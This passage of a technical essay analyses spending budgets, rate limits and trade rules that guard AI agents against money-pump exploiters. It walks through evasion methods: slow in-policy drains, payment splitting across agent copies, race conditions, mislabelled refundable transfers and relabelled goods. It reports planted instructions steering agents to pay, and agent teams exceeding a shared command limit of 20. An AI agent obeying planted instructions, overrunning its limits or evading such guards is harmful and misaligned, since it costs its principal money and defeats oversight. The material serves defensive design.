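Under net counting, incoming money offsets outgoing money. In the simplest version, each sale restores the budget. ChainSecurity's *Code Assessment of the Spark ALM Controller Smart Contracts* (2024) describes the two operations this requires. One deducts an amount from the limit and fails if too little is left. The other adds an amount back, up to the maximum. Without the maximum, an agent could build up spending power by selling things the principal already owned.

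In the running example, each swap takes out $51 and puts back $50, so the budget falls by only $1 each time. The agent can continue until less than $51 is left, after 950 swaps. A budget that counts only the accumulated loss can be much smaller without blocking ordinary buying and selling.

| Budget | Swaps allowed | Principal's loss | Honest trade allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 gross | 19 | $19 | $1,000 of purchases |
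| $1,000, restored by sales | 950 | $950 | Any amount, if sales keep pace with purchases |
| $20 net loss | 20 | $20 | Any amount, if accumulated losses stay within $20 |

The $20 net-loss budget looks like the best of the three, but it is also the hardest to calculate.

### Why a net-loss budget needs trusted prices

Cash is a poor measure of loss. If the agent sells the principal's $500 laptop for $300, a budget restored by sales goes up by $300, although the principal is $200 worse off. If the agent buys a $500 laptop for $500, the budget goes down by $500 and nobody has lost anything. A net-loss budget therefore has to value goods as well as money:

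loss = (cash paid + value of goods given up) − (cash received + value of goods received)

The values must come from a source the counterparty can't influence. If the engine takes the seller's price as the value of the headphones, it records a $147 payment for $147 of goods, and therefore no loss, however many times the agent repeats the purchase.

A full cycle of trades is easier to catch, even with bad prices. Let a, b and c be whatever values the engine assigns to the three items in the running example. The recorded losses on the three swaps are

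(1 + a − c) + (1 + c − b) + (1 + b − a) = 3

The values cancel over a full cycle, so the engine records the true loss of $3 per cycle even if its prices are absurd, as long as they stay constant. If the prices change between swaps, the exploiter may be able to time the trades to hide the loss. For example, if each item is priced $1 higher when the agent receives it than when the agent gives it up, the recorded loss is zero.

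Enzyme, a system for running investment funds on a blockchain, has a policy that sets a net-loss budget to guard against dishonest fund managers. The policy adds up the value a fund loses in trades and compares the total with a tolerance that refills over seven days. A fund with a 10% tolerance can lose 10% in a single trade, and after that only as much as has refilled, roughly another 10% over the week. The policy skips the check for trading routes that Enzyme's council has listed as impossible for a manager to abuse.

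Enzyme's *Known Risks & Mitigations* explains that the policy allows some loss because stopping managers from stealing any value at all would restrict their ordinary work too much. The policy aims to slow theft so that investors have time to notice and withdraw. For example, a manager could route a trade through a pool in which the manager is the only provider of funds, and keep the difference between the pool's price and the market's. Any single trade of this kind can look like ordinary slippage, the gap between the price a trader expects and the price they get. ChainSecurity's *Code Assessment of the Sulu Extensions XV Smart Contracts* (2024) describes a later Enzyme contract that works in much the same way. It totals a fund's losses over a rolling period, blocks the manager's calls once the losses exceed the tolerance, and lets a designated person shut the manager out.

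A recurring spending cap depends on someone monitoring it. An investor in an Enzyme fund can see its value drop and withdraw. A stateless agent won't notice that it has used up its allowance every week for months, so its principal needs an alert when the budget runs low and has to act on it.

It also depends on the price feed. Enzyme values assets with prices published on the blockchain and acknowledges that these can differ from market prices, since a feed may update only after the price has moved by a set percentage. A 1% gap can hide a $1 loss on a $100 item. Enzyme's *Risks* lists compromised price sources as a separate danger and describes slippage limits as guardrails that don't guarantee protection against a malicious manager.

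Good prices also make it possible to combine a per-trade rule with a gross budget. If the engine refuses any trade that loses more than a share s of its value, and a gross budget limits turnover to B, then

loss ≤ s × B

If a rule caps the loss on each trade at 3% and a budget caps daily turnover at $1,000, the principal can't lose more than $30 a day. The per-trade rule alone would be useless against repeated small exploitation, but it becomes quite strong when a budget limits the repetitions. Spark uses a combination of this kind. It assumes that an attacker may take complete control of the program that operates its funds, and it relies on slippage constraints, refilling limits and an emergency freeze to contain the damage. Its instructions for setting the limits specifically mention an operator who makes repeated trades with high slippage.

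### Knight Capital's missing total

On August 1, 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because a program kept repeating orders that it had already filled. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight's order router sent customers' orders to the exchanges in smaller pieces. An old part of its code used to count the shares bought and stop when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using that code in 2003 and moved the counting function elsewhere in 2005. In July 2012, a technician failed to copy new software to one of eight servers, and when trading opened on August 1, incoming orders set off the old code on that server.

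Without the count, the router was like a stateless agent. Another part of Knight's system registered that the orders were complete, but that information never reached the router. In 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. The loss averaged about $115 a trade, which wouldn't have looked alarming on any single trade.

Knight did have a per-order rule, which kept an order's price within 9.5% of the best price on the market. The rule could not have stopped a stream of orders at ordinary prices, and it didn't cover these 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened. Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected it to anything that could block an order. Staff watched the positions on a monitoring screen that didn't display the limits. By the end the positions totaled about $6.65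 billion. Had they grown at a steady pace, they would have passed $2 million in about one second.

American rules already required brokers to use both kinds of control. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains that a broker must reject individual orders with unreasonable prices or sizes, and must also block orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset total. The broker must have direct and exclusive control over these limits, so a customer can't raise its own. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a page from the brokerage industry's self-regulator, reports that some firms still lack order limits or capital thresholds.

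### Proof-Gated Signing

*Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026) contains the most detailed test of a budget against an exploiter who stays within the per-transaction rules. In its system, an AI agent that controls a cryptocurrency wallet proposes a transaction, but only a guard holds the key that can sign it. The guard runs the transaction on a copy of the blockchain to work out what would leave and enter the wallet. It then uses an automated solver to check the result against a policy for every price within 0.5% of the reported one. Finally, it attaches minimum results to the transaction, such as the least amount of a currency that the wallet must receive. The wallet cancels the whole transaction if the outcome falls short, which protects against attackers who change conditions between the check and the trade.

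For each transaction, the value part of the policy uses two quantities:

- L, the unexplained loss, is the value that leaves the wallet, minus the value that comes in, minus payments to approved payees.
- V, the outflow, is the value that leaves the wallet, minus payments to approved payees.

The guard signs only if both of these conditions hold:

L ≤ s × V + f

losses so far in the session + L ≤ W

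Ghosh capped the loss on each transaction at 3% of the trade's value plus $25 (s × V + f), and the cumulative net loss per session at $5,000 (W). A $10,000 swap may lose up to $325, so a swap that loses $180 passes. The guard allows 27 such swaps, which lose $4,860 in total, and refuses the 28th because it would bring the total to $5,040. The policy also has structural rules, such as bans on transfers to unapproved personal accounts and on changes in the ownership of the wallet's contracts.

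The test had 140 harmful scenarios in 14 families and 120 benign ones in 12 families, all using a simulated wallet holding about $1.85 million. A scenario counted as harmful if, without a guard, value reached the attacker or an address from which nobody can recover it, or if the attacker gained control of the wallet's vault. Ghosh compared the full system with weaker guards, including a static allowlist of contracts, functions and recipients.

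| Guard | Harmful scenarios prevented | Benign scenarios passed | Total value lost to attackers or destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | $12.18 million |
| Static allowlist | 71.4% | 83.3% | $558,000 |
| Simulation and policy, without enforced minimums | 57.9% | 97.5% | $855,000 |
| Full system without checks on what payees receive | 86.4% | 97.5% | $80,000 |
| Full system | 93.6% | 97.5% | $42,000 |

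The enforced minimums account for most of the gap between the simulation-only guard and the full system. In 50 scenarios the attacker changed something after the check, for example by raising the fee on a currency. The simulation-only guard missed all 50 and the allowlist missed 40. Under the full system the attacker made no money in any of them. The wallet cancelled 40 of the transactions, and in the other ten the attacker found no profitable move within the minimums. Checking what payees receive accounts for ten of the scenarios prevented. Ghosh added this check after an independent audit found a flaw in the first version.

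All nine failures of the full system came from one family, a slow drain. A misled agent makes 20 to 30 swaps in the attacker's pool, which pays 98.5% of a fair price. With fees, each swap loses about 1.8%, which is within the 3% rule. No version of the per-transaction rule that tolerates a 1.8% trading cost can block this in-policy drain. Without a guard, the attacker gained between $5,700 and $10,800 per scenario. With the $5,000 session budget, the attacker gained between $4,530 and $4,760 in the nine scenarios where swaps went through. In the tenth, the first swap broke the relative rule.

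The budget's effect looks modest here because the drains were short. A drain of 300 swaps would have cost the unguarded wallet about ten times as much, while the budget would have stopped it at the same $5,000. But the attacker still takes most of the budget every time, so Ghosh classes these losses as bounded, not prevented. The allowlist stopped the slow drain only because the attacker's pool was not on the list. It would have let through the same drain in an approved pool.

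Reviewing each transaction with a language model didn't help either. Ghosh had Claude Opus 5.5 judge transactions from half of the first 24 families' scenarios and told it to consider each one independently. It stopped none of the five slow drains in that set. Like the agent, a reviewer that treats every swap as a separate case doesn't take earlier swaps into account, even if it judges each one more carefully.

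### What the session budget refused by mistake

Ghosh tested how the budget affected honest trading by running five sessions of 40 random benign transactions each. The guard passed 183 of the 200. It refused nine because the budget had run out, which happened in three sessions, after 23 to 31 transactions. It also refused four large swaps that broke the relative rule and four faulty requests that would have failed anyway, such as withdrawing more than the wallet held.

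The nine refusals happened because the budget counts ordinary fees and price movements as losses. A legitimate session can therefore use up its $5,000 in about as many transactions as one that is being slowly drained, and the running total alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

Ghosh suggests making the budget grow with trading volume, or measuring losses against the expected cost of a trade. If the budget were 2% of turnover, however, a drain of 1.8% per swap would never exhaust it, because every swap would add more to the budget than it used. Measuring against expected cost is more promising. If an honest swap costs 0.5%, the guard would charge only the excess 1.3% to the budget, and honest trades would use almost none of it. But the guard would need an estimate of what an honest swap costs, which again depends on trusted prices.

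Price errors affected the test results. In the sessions above, a simulated trader brought the pools back to the reported prices after every transaction. When Ghosh left that trader out, the pools drifted from those prices and only 155 of the 200 benign transactions passed. Three benign swaps were refused in the main test for a similar reason. These swaps, of about $100,000 to $117,000, actually cost 2.2% to 2.6%, but could have cost more than 3% at the least favourable price within the 0.5% margin.

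### How far the results carry over

One person designed both the guard and the scenarios, so the 93.6% describes how the system handles these 14 families and doesn't predict how it would do against attackers in general. Ghosh acknowledges this and partly compensates by measuring harm from the attacker's balance and including three families built to exploit the guard's known weak points. The pools and the price source are simplified, the attackers are scripted, and nobody has yet measured how often real transactions change between check and execution. The result for the slow drain depends less on these details than the overall rate does, because the guard refuses any swap that would take the recorded loss past the $5,000 budget, whatever the pool looks like.

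For a stateless agent, the more serious limitation is that the budget resets to $5,000 every session. An attacker can take $4,700 in each one, so the principal's loss grows with the number of sessions. In the running example, every swap has its own session. A guard that starts a new session whenever the agent does would never record a loss above $1, so it would approve all 2,880 swaps a day.

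## One budget for many sessions and copies

A $100 daily budget can protect the principal well or not at all, depending on whether it applies to each session, each copy of the agent or all the copies together. Suppose the principal runs 20 copies of the agent from the running example, and an exploiter makes 120 swaps an hour with each.

| Whose spending the $100 budget counts | Most the principal can lose in a day |
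|---|---|
| Each session's (one $1 swap) | $57,600, the same as without a budget |
| Each copy's | $2,000 |
| The principal's, across all copies | $100 |

With N separate budgets of B each, the bound for one period is

loss ≤ N × B

N is the number of budgets opened in the period, which can be larger than the number of copies running at once. If a restarted agent gets a new budget, an exploiter can obtain another one by making the agent crash. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026), a defence against attacks that run up an agent's computing costs, ties each budget to a permanent identity for the task, so retrying the task or restarting or renaming the agent doesn't create a second budget.

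Stripe's *Issuing for agents* describes payment cards for AI agents, with limits that apply either to one card or to all of a cardholder's cards. According to Stripe's *spending controls*, a new card has a default limit of $500 a day. A principal who gives 20 copies of an agent a card each and keeps the defaults allows them to spend $10,000 a day in total.

Heng (2026) proves in *Global Coherence* that agents who each check only their own spending cannot protect a shared budget. If $10 is available, two agents can each correctly conclude that they may spend $6, and together they spend $12.

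Showing agents their shared total reduces overuse but doesn't reliably keep them within the limit. Heng gave teams of three AI agents a task with a limit of 20 commands for the whole team. In five ordinary runs, the teams issued between 57 and 72 commands. When the agents could see the live count, the median fell from 70 to 29, but four of five teams still went over. When the surrounding software refused the 21st command, every team stopped at exactly 20 and got about as much of the task done as before. Fixed quotas of 14 commands for one agent and 6 for another also kept all five runs within the limit. Five runs per condition is a small sample, but software that refuses extra commands enforces the limit whatever the agents do. An earlier version of Heng's guard made no difference because it counted a different quantity from the one the task limited, so a shared ledger has to count the same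 quantity as the limit.

### Fifty purchasing agents

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated a company with fifty purchasing agents, each responsible for one product line. Each agent may place orders of up to $50,000 at a limited rate. The company tolerates $250,000 of exposure per trading day, where exposure is spending it can't recover through cancellations, returns or other means.

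A simulated day has 1,000 steps. In an ordinary step, each agent has a 1 in 2,000 chance of proposing an order. For 50 steps, an alert about rising prices raises that chance to 1 in 20, because every agent then has the same reason to buy. A typical order is worth about $15,000, and the company recovers three quarters of an order's value on average. Recovery varies, so the shared ledger charges each order 52% of its value, which covers the actual loss in 95% of cases. The ledger blocks any order that would take the day's charges above $250,000.

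Every order passed the local limits, and the company exceeded its tolerance in all 300 runs. Average exposure was 2.4 times the tolerance, or about $600,000. With the shared ledger, the company stayed within its tolerance in all 300 runs, and average exposure was 0.48 times the tolerance, or about $120,000. The ledger's charges allow $250,000 ÷ 0.52, or about $481,000, of orders before it is full, and the company fails to recover a quarter of that amount.

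The gap widens as the company adds agents, as the N × B bound suggests. Under local limits, exposure stayed within the tolerance with ten agents, but reached 9.7 times the tolerance with 200 and 48 times, or $12 million, with 1,000. The shared ledger kept exposure near 0.48 times the tolerance at every size.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also tried a circuit breaker, which stops all the agents once observed losses reach the tolerance. Exposure ended at 1.03 times the tolerance with instant information and at 2.2 times with a delay of 50 steps. The breaker acts after losses have happened, whereas the ledger blocks an order before it is placed.

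### Splitting one payment into many

A per-transaction cap gives an attacker a reason to split payments. In the simulation, colluding agents split a $1.5 million transfer into payments small enough to pass every local limit. The full amount went through, and exposure reached 3.9 times the tolerance. The shared ledger allowed $459,000 through, however finely the attackers divided the transfer, because it deducts from the budget based on the value transferred, not the number of payments. One payment of $50,000 uses $26,000 of the budget, and so do fifty payments of $1,000.

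An exploiter can split a large payment across copies of an agent as well as over time. If 20 copies each pay the exploiter $5, each payment looks harmless, and only a ledger that covers all 20 copies shows the $100 total.

Copies of one agent are also likely to fail together. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler analysed 38,452 recorded agent runs from two public benchmarks. In one benchmark, researchers had planted malicious instructions in material that agents would read while doing different tasks. On average, a planted instruction produced the same outside action, such as a payment, in 84% of the runs that encountered it, and the lowest rate for any instruction was 48%. An exploiter who finds an offer that one copy accepts can expect many of the others to accept it too.

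### Charges that are too low

The ledger caps total charges, so it limits losses only if each charge is right. When the colluding agents labelled their final transfers as refundable, the ledger charged too little for them. The attackers then moved $1.0 million, and the company exceeded its tolerance in 77% of runs. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler propose that trusted software work out each payment's type from the tool and service the agent is calling, and charge anything it doesn't recognise at the most expensive matching rate.

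Charges can also be wrong when nobody lies. An event that makes every agent buy may also make it harder to get money back. In one test, the alert cut average recovery from 75% to 25%, so orders in the burst lost an average of 75% of their value, but the ledger still charged 52%. The company exceeded its tolerance in 59% of runs while the ledger showed nothing unusual. Raising the charges during the burst worked well only if it happened almost immediately. A delay of five steps left 39% of runs over the tolerance, and a delay of ten steps was no better than doing nothing.

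Overcharging is easier to notice than undercharging. When the ledger charged half the correct amount, 32% of runs exceeded the tolerance without any warning. When it charged four times the correct amount, the agents completed only 5% of the business they proposed, which a manager would hear about quickly.

A budget that counts cash avoids these errors. In the running example, each $1 payment uses $1 of the budget, however it is labeled. But a cash cap also loses business. On a mix of refundable and final purchases, the ledger with accurate charges let through 1.8 times as much value as a cap on cash. For a principal who mostly buys inexpensive goods, a cash total may still be better, since it needs no estimates of what can be recovered.

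The simulation probably overstates how safe the ledger is, because it draws charges from the same distribution as the losses, while a real company would have to estimate the charges. It probably also overstates how much the ledger hinders honest work, because refunds never restore the budget.

### When several copies check the same balance

A shared ledger can still fail if copies use it at the same moment. Suppose the principal's $100 budget has $1 left, and 20 copies each request a $1 swap.

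1. The policy engine receives the first request, reads $99 spent, finds that $99 + $1 is within the budget, and approves.
2. Before that payment reaches the ledger, the engine reads the same $99 for the other 19 copies and approves their requests too.
3. All 20 copies pay.
4. The ledger records the payments and now shows $119.

Every check was correct for the balance that the engine read. If k copies can pass the check before any payment appears in the ledger, and each can pay up to p, then

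loss ≤ B + (k − 1) × p

Here that is $100 + 19 × $1 = $119. A per-transaction cap helps here because it keeps p small. With a $50 cap and larger trades, the same 20 copies could overshoot the budget by $950.

The size of k depends on how long a payment takes to show up in the total. Stripe warns that its spending totals may lag by up to 30 seconds. At 120 swaps an hour each, 20 copies make 20 swaps in 30 seconds, and an exploiter who knows about the delay can fit in many more.

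Programmers call this a race, and it long predates AI agents. Qiu, Shao and colleagues (2022) studied 157 races in web applications and mention Flexcoin, which went bankrupt after someone overdrew a wallet this way. According to Warszawski and Bailis (2017), in *ACIDRain*, such errors can stay hidden when traffic is light, but an attacker can trigger them by sending requests at the same time. Ling, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*, found a similar gap in software for a popular agent payment protocol. The software verified payments before settling them, so buyers could obtain several deliveries from a seller for one payment.

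In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) reproduced the race with AI agents. Three sub-agents shared a budget of 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent, and each sub-agent made one 23-unit call to a language model. The budget covered two calls but not all three, which cost 69 units. The unguarded program checked the balance before each call and recorded the cost afterwards. All three sub-agents passed the check before any had recorded its cost, and the program overspent in all 30 runs.

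Khan then added a lock, which lets only one sub-agent use the ledger at a time, and made each sub-agent set money aside before its call. The program overspent in 0 of 30 runs, but it did less work than the budget allowed. It set aside 31 units per call because it couldn't know the exact cost in advance. Two calls would have cost 46 units, but the program had to set aside 62 for them, so only one sub-agent could proceed.

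Khan switched off most of the model's randomness, so the 30 runs were nearly identical. They show how the race works, but not how often it would happen in practice. The program overspent whenever three calls cost more than the budget.

### Reserving money before paying it

The lock works because it makes the check and the update atomic, meaning that nothing else can change the ledger between them. A payment then goes through these steps:

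1. The engine locks the ledger and checks that spent + reserved + p ≤ B.
2. If so, it adds p to the reserved amount. If not, it refuses the request.
3. It unlocks the ledger and sends the payment.
4. When the payment succeeds, the engine moves p from reserved to spent. If the payment definitely fails, it releases the reservation.

The first of the 20 copies reserves the last $1 in the budget. The engine then finds $99 spent and $1 reserved, so it refuses the other 19. Ciliberto and colleagues trace the method to database research by Patrick O'Neil in 1986.

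*Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running AI agents, separates lasting reservations from a quick check that reserves nothing. The quick check can turn away a request that obviously won't fit, but it can't protect a shared budget on its own, because several requests may pass it at the same time and together exceed the budget. *AESP* reserves each amount in the same step as the check, so no other request can be processed in between.

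Reservations can also cover several ledgers. In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's design, an order must fit the budgets of the agent, the workflow and the whole company. The software reserves the amount in all three or in none. On one computer, with the ledgers in memory, a reservation and its confirmation took about 2.6 millionths of a second. A real ledger would be slower because it would have to save each entry and might have to coordinate several computers. The accounting itself, however, adds almost nothing to the time an agent needs to decide on a purchase.

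### Payments that never get an answer

Sometimes the engine sends a payment and gets no reply. Releasing the reservation after a time limit can then push spending over the budget, as Zhu and Wang (2026) explain in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*. Suppose a principal allows two payments, one each for workers A and B. B makes its payment. A sends its own, but the reply is lost, so the software treats A as failed and gives its allowance to B. B pays again, and then A's original payment goes through, so the principal has made three payments under a limit of two.

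Stopping an agent may not cancel a payment it has already requested. Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *TrustBound*, describe a travel company that pauses its hotel-booking agent after a $200 payment gets no reply. The payment may still be waiting at the payment provider and may complete minutes later. The $200 has to stay reserved, and unavailable for other purchases, until the provider confirms that it has made the payment or never will. An unreliable provider can therefore leave much of the budget reserved but unspent.

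A shared budget is harder to enforce when copies lose contact with the ledger. If two disconnected copies can both spend the last $1, they may exceed the budget, since neither can check whether the other has spent it. Zhu and Wang show that copies can safely keep spending while disconnected only if each already has an exclusive share. A principal with 20 copies and a $100 budget could give each copy $5. The N × B bound is then 20 × $5 = $100, the intended total, but a copy that needs $8 can't use another copy's unspent $5.

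An agent that hires helpers can divide its budget in the same way. In *Concordat* (2026), software for coordinating AI agents, a helper's allowance comes out of the budget of the agent that hired it. An early version accepted negative allowances, so an agent with $100 could raise its own budget to $150 by giving a helper −$50. The next version fixed this.

### Reported overruns

Khan searched the public issue trackers of 21 open-source projects and collected 63 confirmed incidents of agents overspending from 2023 to 2026. One user reported an unintended bill of about $2,150, and another lost $235 in four days. The catalogue has another 47 entries that describe a missing or faulty budget control without a confirmed overrun, mostly admissions by developers and requests from users. A second person classified the entries independently and largely agreed with Khan about which were confirmed incidents.

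Most of the 110 entries are accidental bills for using AI models, so they don't show exploiters draining wallets. They are still relevant because the software needed the same kind of cumulative limit. In the largest group, with 27 entries, agents kept retrying something that failed. Khan places 11 in the group that inspired the race experiment, in which several sub-agents draw on one budget. The two raters agreed only moderately about these groups, so the counts are rough.

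The catalogue doesn't measure how common overruns are. Khan chose projects that offered a budget setting or already had a complaint about costs, then searched them for words such as "runaway" and "infinite loop". The sample leaves out commercial platforms with private records, and nobody knows how many agents ran without trouble over the same period. As a check, Khan looked at 20 popular projects chosen without those search terms and found at least one likely report in 12 of them (60%). This figure counts projects, so it doesn't show what share of agents overspend.

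### Using up the shared budget

Unlike separate budgets, a shared budget lets whoever uses it up stop every copy's work. In the running example, an exploiter who trades with all 20 copies spends the $100 in two and a half minutes. One who can reach only a single copy needs 50 minutes, but still stops all 20 until the budget renews. If each copy had its own $5 budget, this second exploiter would take $5 and stop one copy. A competitor might want to stop all 20 even without profiting from the trades.

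Honest agents can also use up a shared budget. In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulation, a budget equal to the company's tolerance let through all routine orders before a burst of orders, but only 14% of the burst itself. Later orders had to wait until the budget renewed. Halving the budget still let through 93% of routine orders. Doubling it left more room for the burst, but up to 33% of runs then exceeded the tolerance.

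The simulation included several remedies, among them sub-budgets, which protect one group of agents from another. When one workflow misbehaved, another workflow sharing its budget could complete only 48% of its work. A sub-budget of 60% of the total raised this to 89%.

Fair shares limit how much any one agent can spend. With a limit of 5% of the budget per agent, the amount that attackers could move by splitting payments fell from $459,000 to $200,000. But twenty colluding agents with 5% each can still use up the whole budget. The cap on total spending held against 40 colluders, which protects the company's money but leaves honest agents nothing to spend. Fair shares therefore work best against an exploiter who has misled a few copies, and do little against an offer that works on all of them.

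Re-authorisation lets a designated person or system approve further orders after the budget runs out. Approving up to 50 orders per period restored 93% of the work after the burst and added $75,000 of exposure. The approvals come out of a separate, recorded allowance, so they don't raise the ordinary budget. They need their own limit, because an exploiter who can get an agent to request money can also get it to request approvals. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler leave approved exposure out when they count overdrawn runs, so a principal who wants the total loss has to add it back.

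An attacker can also block honest work without paying for anything by getting agents to reserve money and never complete the purchase. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler suggest letting old reservations expire. Because payments can go through late, this is safe only for reservations whose payments the engine hasn't yet sent.

None of these remedies deals with a patient exploiter. When attackers spread a campaign over three budget periods, renewing the budget each time let 72% of it through. A single longer-term limit of 1.5 times the tolerance either shut down all spending or made no difference.

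## Rate limits and rules about which trades are allowed

An exploiter can outlast a renewing budget because the budget limits how much the agent spends but not which trades it makes. A rate limit has the same weakness, since capping the number of swaps per hour or day slows a cycle of trades without ending it. A trade restriction can prevent the cycle altogether. In the running example, the agent can't complete a single cycle if the policy engine always refuses the swap from B back to A.

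### The token bucket

Network engineers often limit traffic with a token bucket. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter of an online networking textbook, describes an imaginary bucket that fills with tokens at a steady rate until it is full. Sending a packet uses one token, and a sender who finds the bucket empty has exceeded the limit. A policy engine can limit trades the same way, taking one token for each swap and refusing the swap when less than one token is left.

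The bucket has two settings: the burst b, which is the number of tokens it can hold, and the refill rate r. As with Spark's refilling budget, the most that can pass in any period of length T is a full bucket plus the refill:

trades ≤ b + rT

Le Boudec and Thiran's *Network Calculus* applies this bound to every interval, so an exploiter can't get around it by choosing when to start.

With b = 10 and r = 10 an hour, the exploiter in the running example makes ten swaps in the first four and a half minutes and then about one every six minutes. The exploiter can make at most 10 + 10 × 24 = 250 swaps in a day, so the principal can lose at most $250, compared with $2,880 without the limit. Over 30 days, the principal can lose at most $7,210.

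A simpler rate limit, which resets its count every hour, has the same flaw as a budget that resets at midnight. The token bucket never allows more than ten trades at once, but it can allow 20 over a full hour. A principal who wants at most ten trades in any hour could set both b and r to 5.

A principal can combine two buckets, just as it can combine daily and monthly budgets. Suppose the engine also takes a token from a second bucket with b = 30 and r = 1 an hour. An honest agent can still make 30 trades in two hours, but an exploiter can make at most 54 in a day and 750 in 30 days.

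The textbook lists three ways to treat a packet that exceeds the limit: delay it, drop it or mark it. Dropping is usually the safest choice for a payment, because a delayed payment still reaches the exploiter, and the price may be out of date by then. Marking helps only if a person reviews the marked payment before the money moves.

Like a shared budget, the token bucket has to cover all of the principal's sessions and copies. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes a similar token bucket for access to the company's models, with limits that apply to a whole organisation.

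An exploiter who can't trade more often can try to take more each time. If c is the most the agent can lose on one trade,

loss ≤ c × (b + rT)

An agent tricked into losing the full amount on every trade would lose $12,500 over 250 trades with a $50 per-transaction cap, so a rate limit needs a low cap alongside it.

### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period makes the agent wait between trades. A wait of length d after every trade is equivalent to a token bucket with b = 1 and r = 1/d. A one-day wait would cut the loss in the running example to about $1 a day, but the agent could then buy only one thing a day, whatever the purpose.

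A wait that applies only to buying back is much less restrictive. Suppose the engine refuses any swap that would return an item the agent gave up less than seven days ago. If there are k items, the agent can make at most k − 1 swaps in any period shorter than seven days before it runs out of new ones. In the running example, the exploiter gets two swaps a week, which comes to $10 over 30 days. First purchases go through without delay. The rule requires a ledger of the date on which the agent gave up each item.

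Waiting helps people partly because they may change their minds, but a stateless agent that sees the same offer tomorrow has no new reason to decide differently. Waiting can still help if a second session has to confirm each trade and the agent's choices vary. If each session independently accepts a bad swap with probability q, both accept with probability q². For q = 0.1, the loss from 120 offers an hour falls from $12 to $1.20 an hour. Assuming independence is optimistic, since copies of one model often fall for the same trick, and an agent that accepts every time gets no protection.

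### Minimum trade sizes

*Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump*, a short online essay, points out that a money pump needs payments small enough for the agent to accept. An agent may prefer A to B and still not prefer A to B plus $1. The exploiter can then ask for less, or offer a lottery in which the agent pays $1 with some small probability. But there may be no payment or probability small enough. In that case the agent will trade around the cycle for free, losing nothing except the cost of trading.

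The essay treats this as a curiosity with few consequences, but a principal could cause it deliberately by prohibiting small payments. Suppose the agent in the running example would pay up to $1.50 for each swap. If every payment must be at least $2, the exploiter can't charge for any of the swaps.

The minimum has to exceed the most the agent would pay for any one swap in the cycle. If the agent would pay $2 for C and make the other two swaps for free, the exploiter still takes $2 per cycle. There are other ways around the rule too:

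- The exploiter can swap five items at once and charge $5.
- The exploiter can charge $2 on the toss of a coin, which costs the agent $1 on average.
- The exploiter can record the swap as a $51 purchase and a $50 sale, both far above the minimum. Blocking this would require prices to move in steps of at least $2.

A minimum also blocks legitimate small purchases, such as data that an agent buys one request at a time. It does not prevent a $17 premium on headphones, which is well above any minimum a shopper would tolerate. It is the weakest limit discussed here and mainly useful when the principal knows that the agent would pay very little for each swap.

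### The one-way rule

Cycles are impossible if the items have a fixed order and the agent may swap an item only for a later one. With the order A, C, B, the agent may swap A for C, C for B, or A for B, but never B for A.

If the items are numbered from 1 to k in that order, every permitted swap raises the number of the item the agent holds by at least 1. The number starts at 1 or higher and can't exceed k, so the agent makes at most k − 1 swaps. In the running example, the limit is two swaps and a loss of $2 per item. The engine needs to store only the order, so it can check each swap without knowing about earlier ones.

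A fixed list of permitted swaps prevents cycles only if the items can be ordered so that every permitted swap moves forward. If a list contains no cycle, at least one item has no permitted swap leading to it. Otherwise one could trace swaps backwards forever and, with a limited number of items, eventually meet the same item twice, which would be a cycle. Placing the item that no swap leads to first, removing it from the list and repeating the process with the remaining items produces the order.

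The order determines what the agent can end up with. A principal who values A most should put A last, so that an agent holding A can't swap it away.

Cash needs a place in the order too. Otherwise the agent can sell B for $50, buy A for $51 and complete the cycle. If cash comes first, the agent can buy but never sell, which would suit many shopping agents. A money pump can't work on such an agent, but a seller can still charge it $147 for $130 headphones every day until its cash runs out. The rule also doesn't limit what the agent pays for a permitted swap. With three items and a $50 per-transaction cap, the loss could reach $100 per item instead of $2.

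### The price-list rule

A price list can stop cycles without prohibiting any particular swap. The principal gives every item a listed value, and the engine permits a swap only if

listed value received ≥ listed value given up + payment

Write v(A), v(B) and v(C) for the listed values, and suppose the agent goes from A to C to B and back to A, paying p₁, p₂ and p₃. A payment is negative if the agent receives money. The rule requires

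p₁ ≤ v(C) − v(A)

p₂ ≤ v(B) − v(C)

p₃ ≤ v(A) − v(B)

Adding these up gives p₁ + p₂ + p₃ ≤ 0, because the listed values cancel, as they do in a net-loss budget. The same happens around a cycle of any length, so as long as the list stays the same, the agent never makes a net payment to return to where it started. Unlike a net-loss budget, the price-list rule doesn't need a running total.

If the list values each item at $50, the engine refuses all three paid swaps. If it values A at $50, C at $51 and B at $52, the agent can swap A and $1 for C, then C and $1 for B. To trade A back to the agent for B, the exploiter would have to add at least $2.

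The rule also prevents some losses that involve no cycle, because no permitted trade can reduce the total of the agent's cash and the listed value of its goods. If the headphones have a listed value of $130, the engine blocks the agent from buying them for $147, however persuasive the listing is.

This protection disappears if the rule allows even a small loss on each trade. If the engine tolerates a shortfall of five cents to cover fees, an exploiter can take five cents on every swap, which adds up to $144 a day at 2,880 swaps. Adding the token bucket described above limits the loss to $12.50 a day.

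### Getting around the two rules

The easiest way for an exploiter to get around these rules is to relabel the goods. Suppose the agent holds B, and the exploiter offers A as "A, new edition". If the engine adds unknown items to the end of the one-way order, the agent can pay $1 for the new edition, another $1 for a new edition of C, and so on for as long as the exploiter can invent names. A price list fails similarly if the engine lets the seller set the value of a new item. The engine can refuse items that aren't on the list, but it also has to identify goods by something other than the seller's description. Otherwise the exploiter can pass off a worn-out A as a new one.

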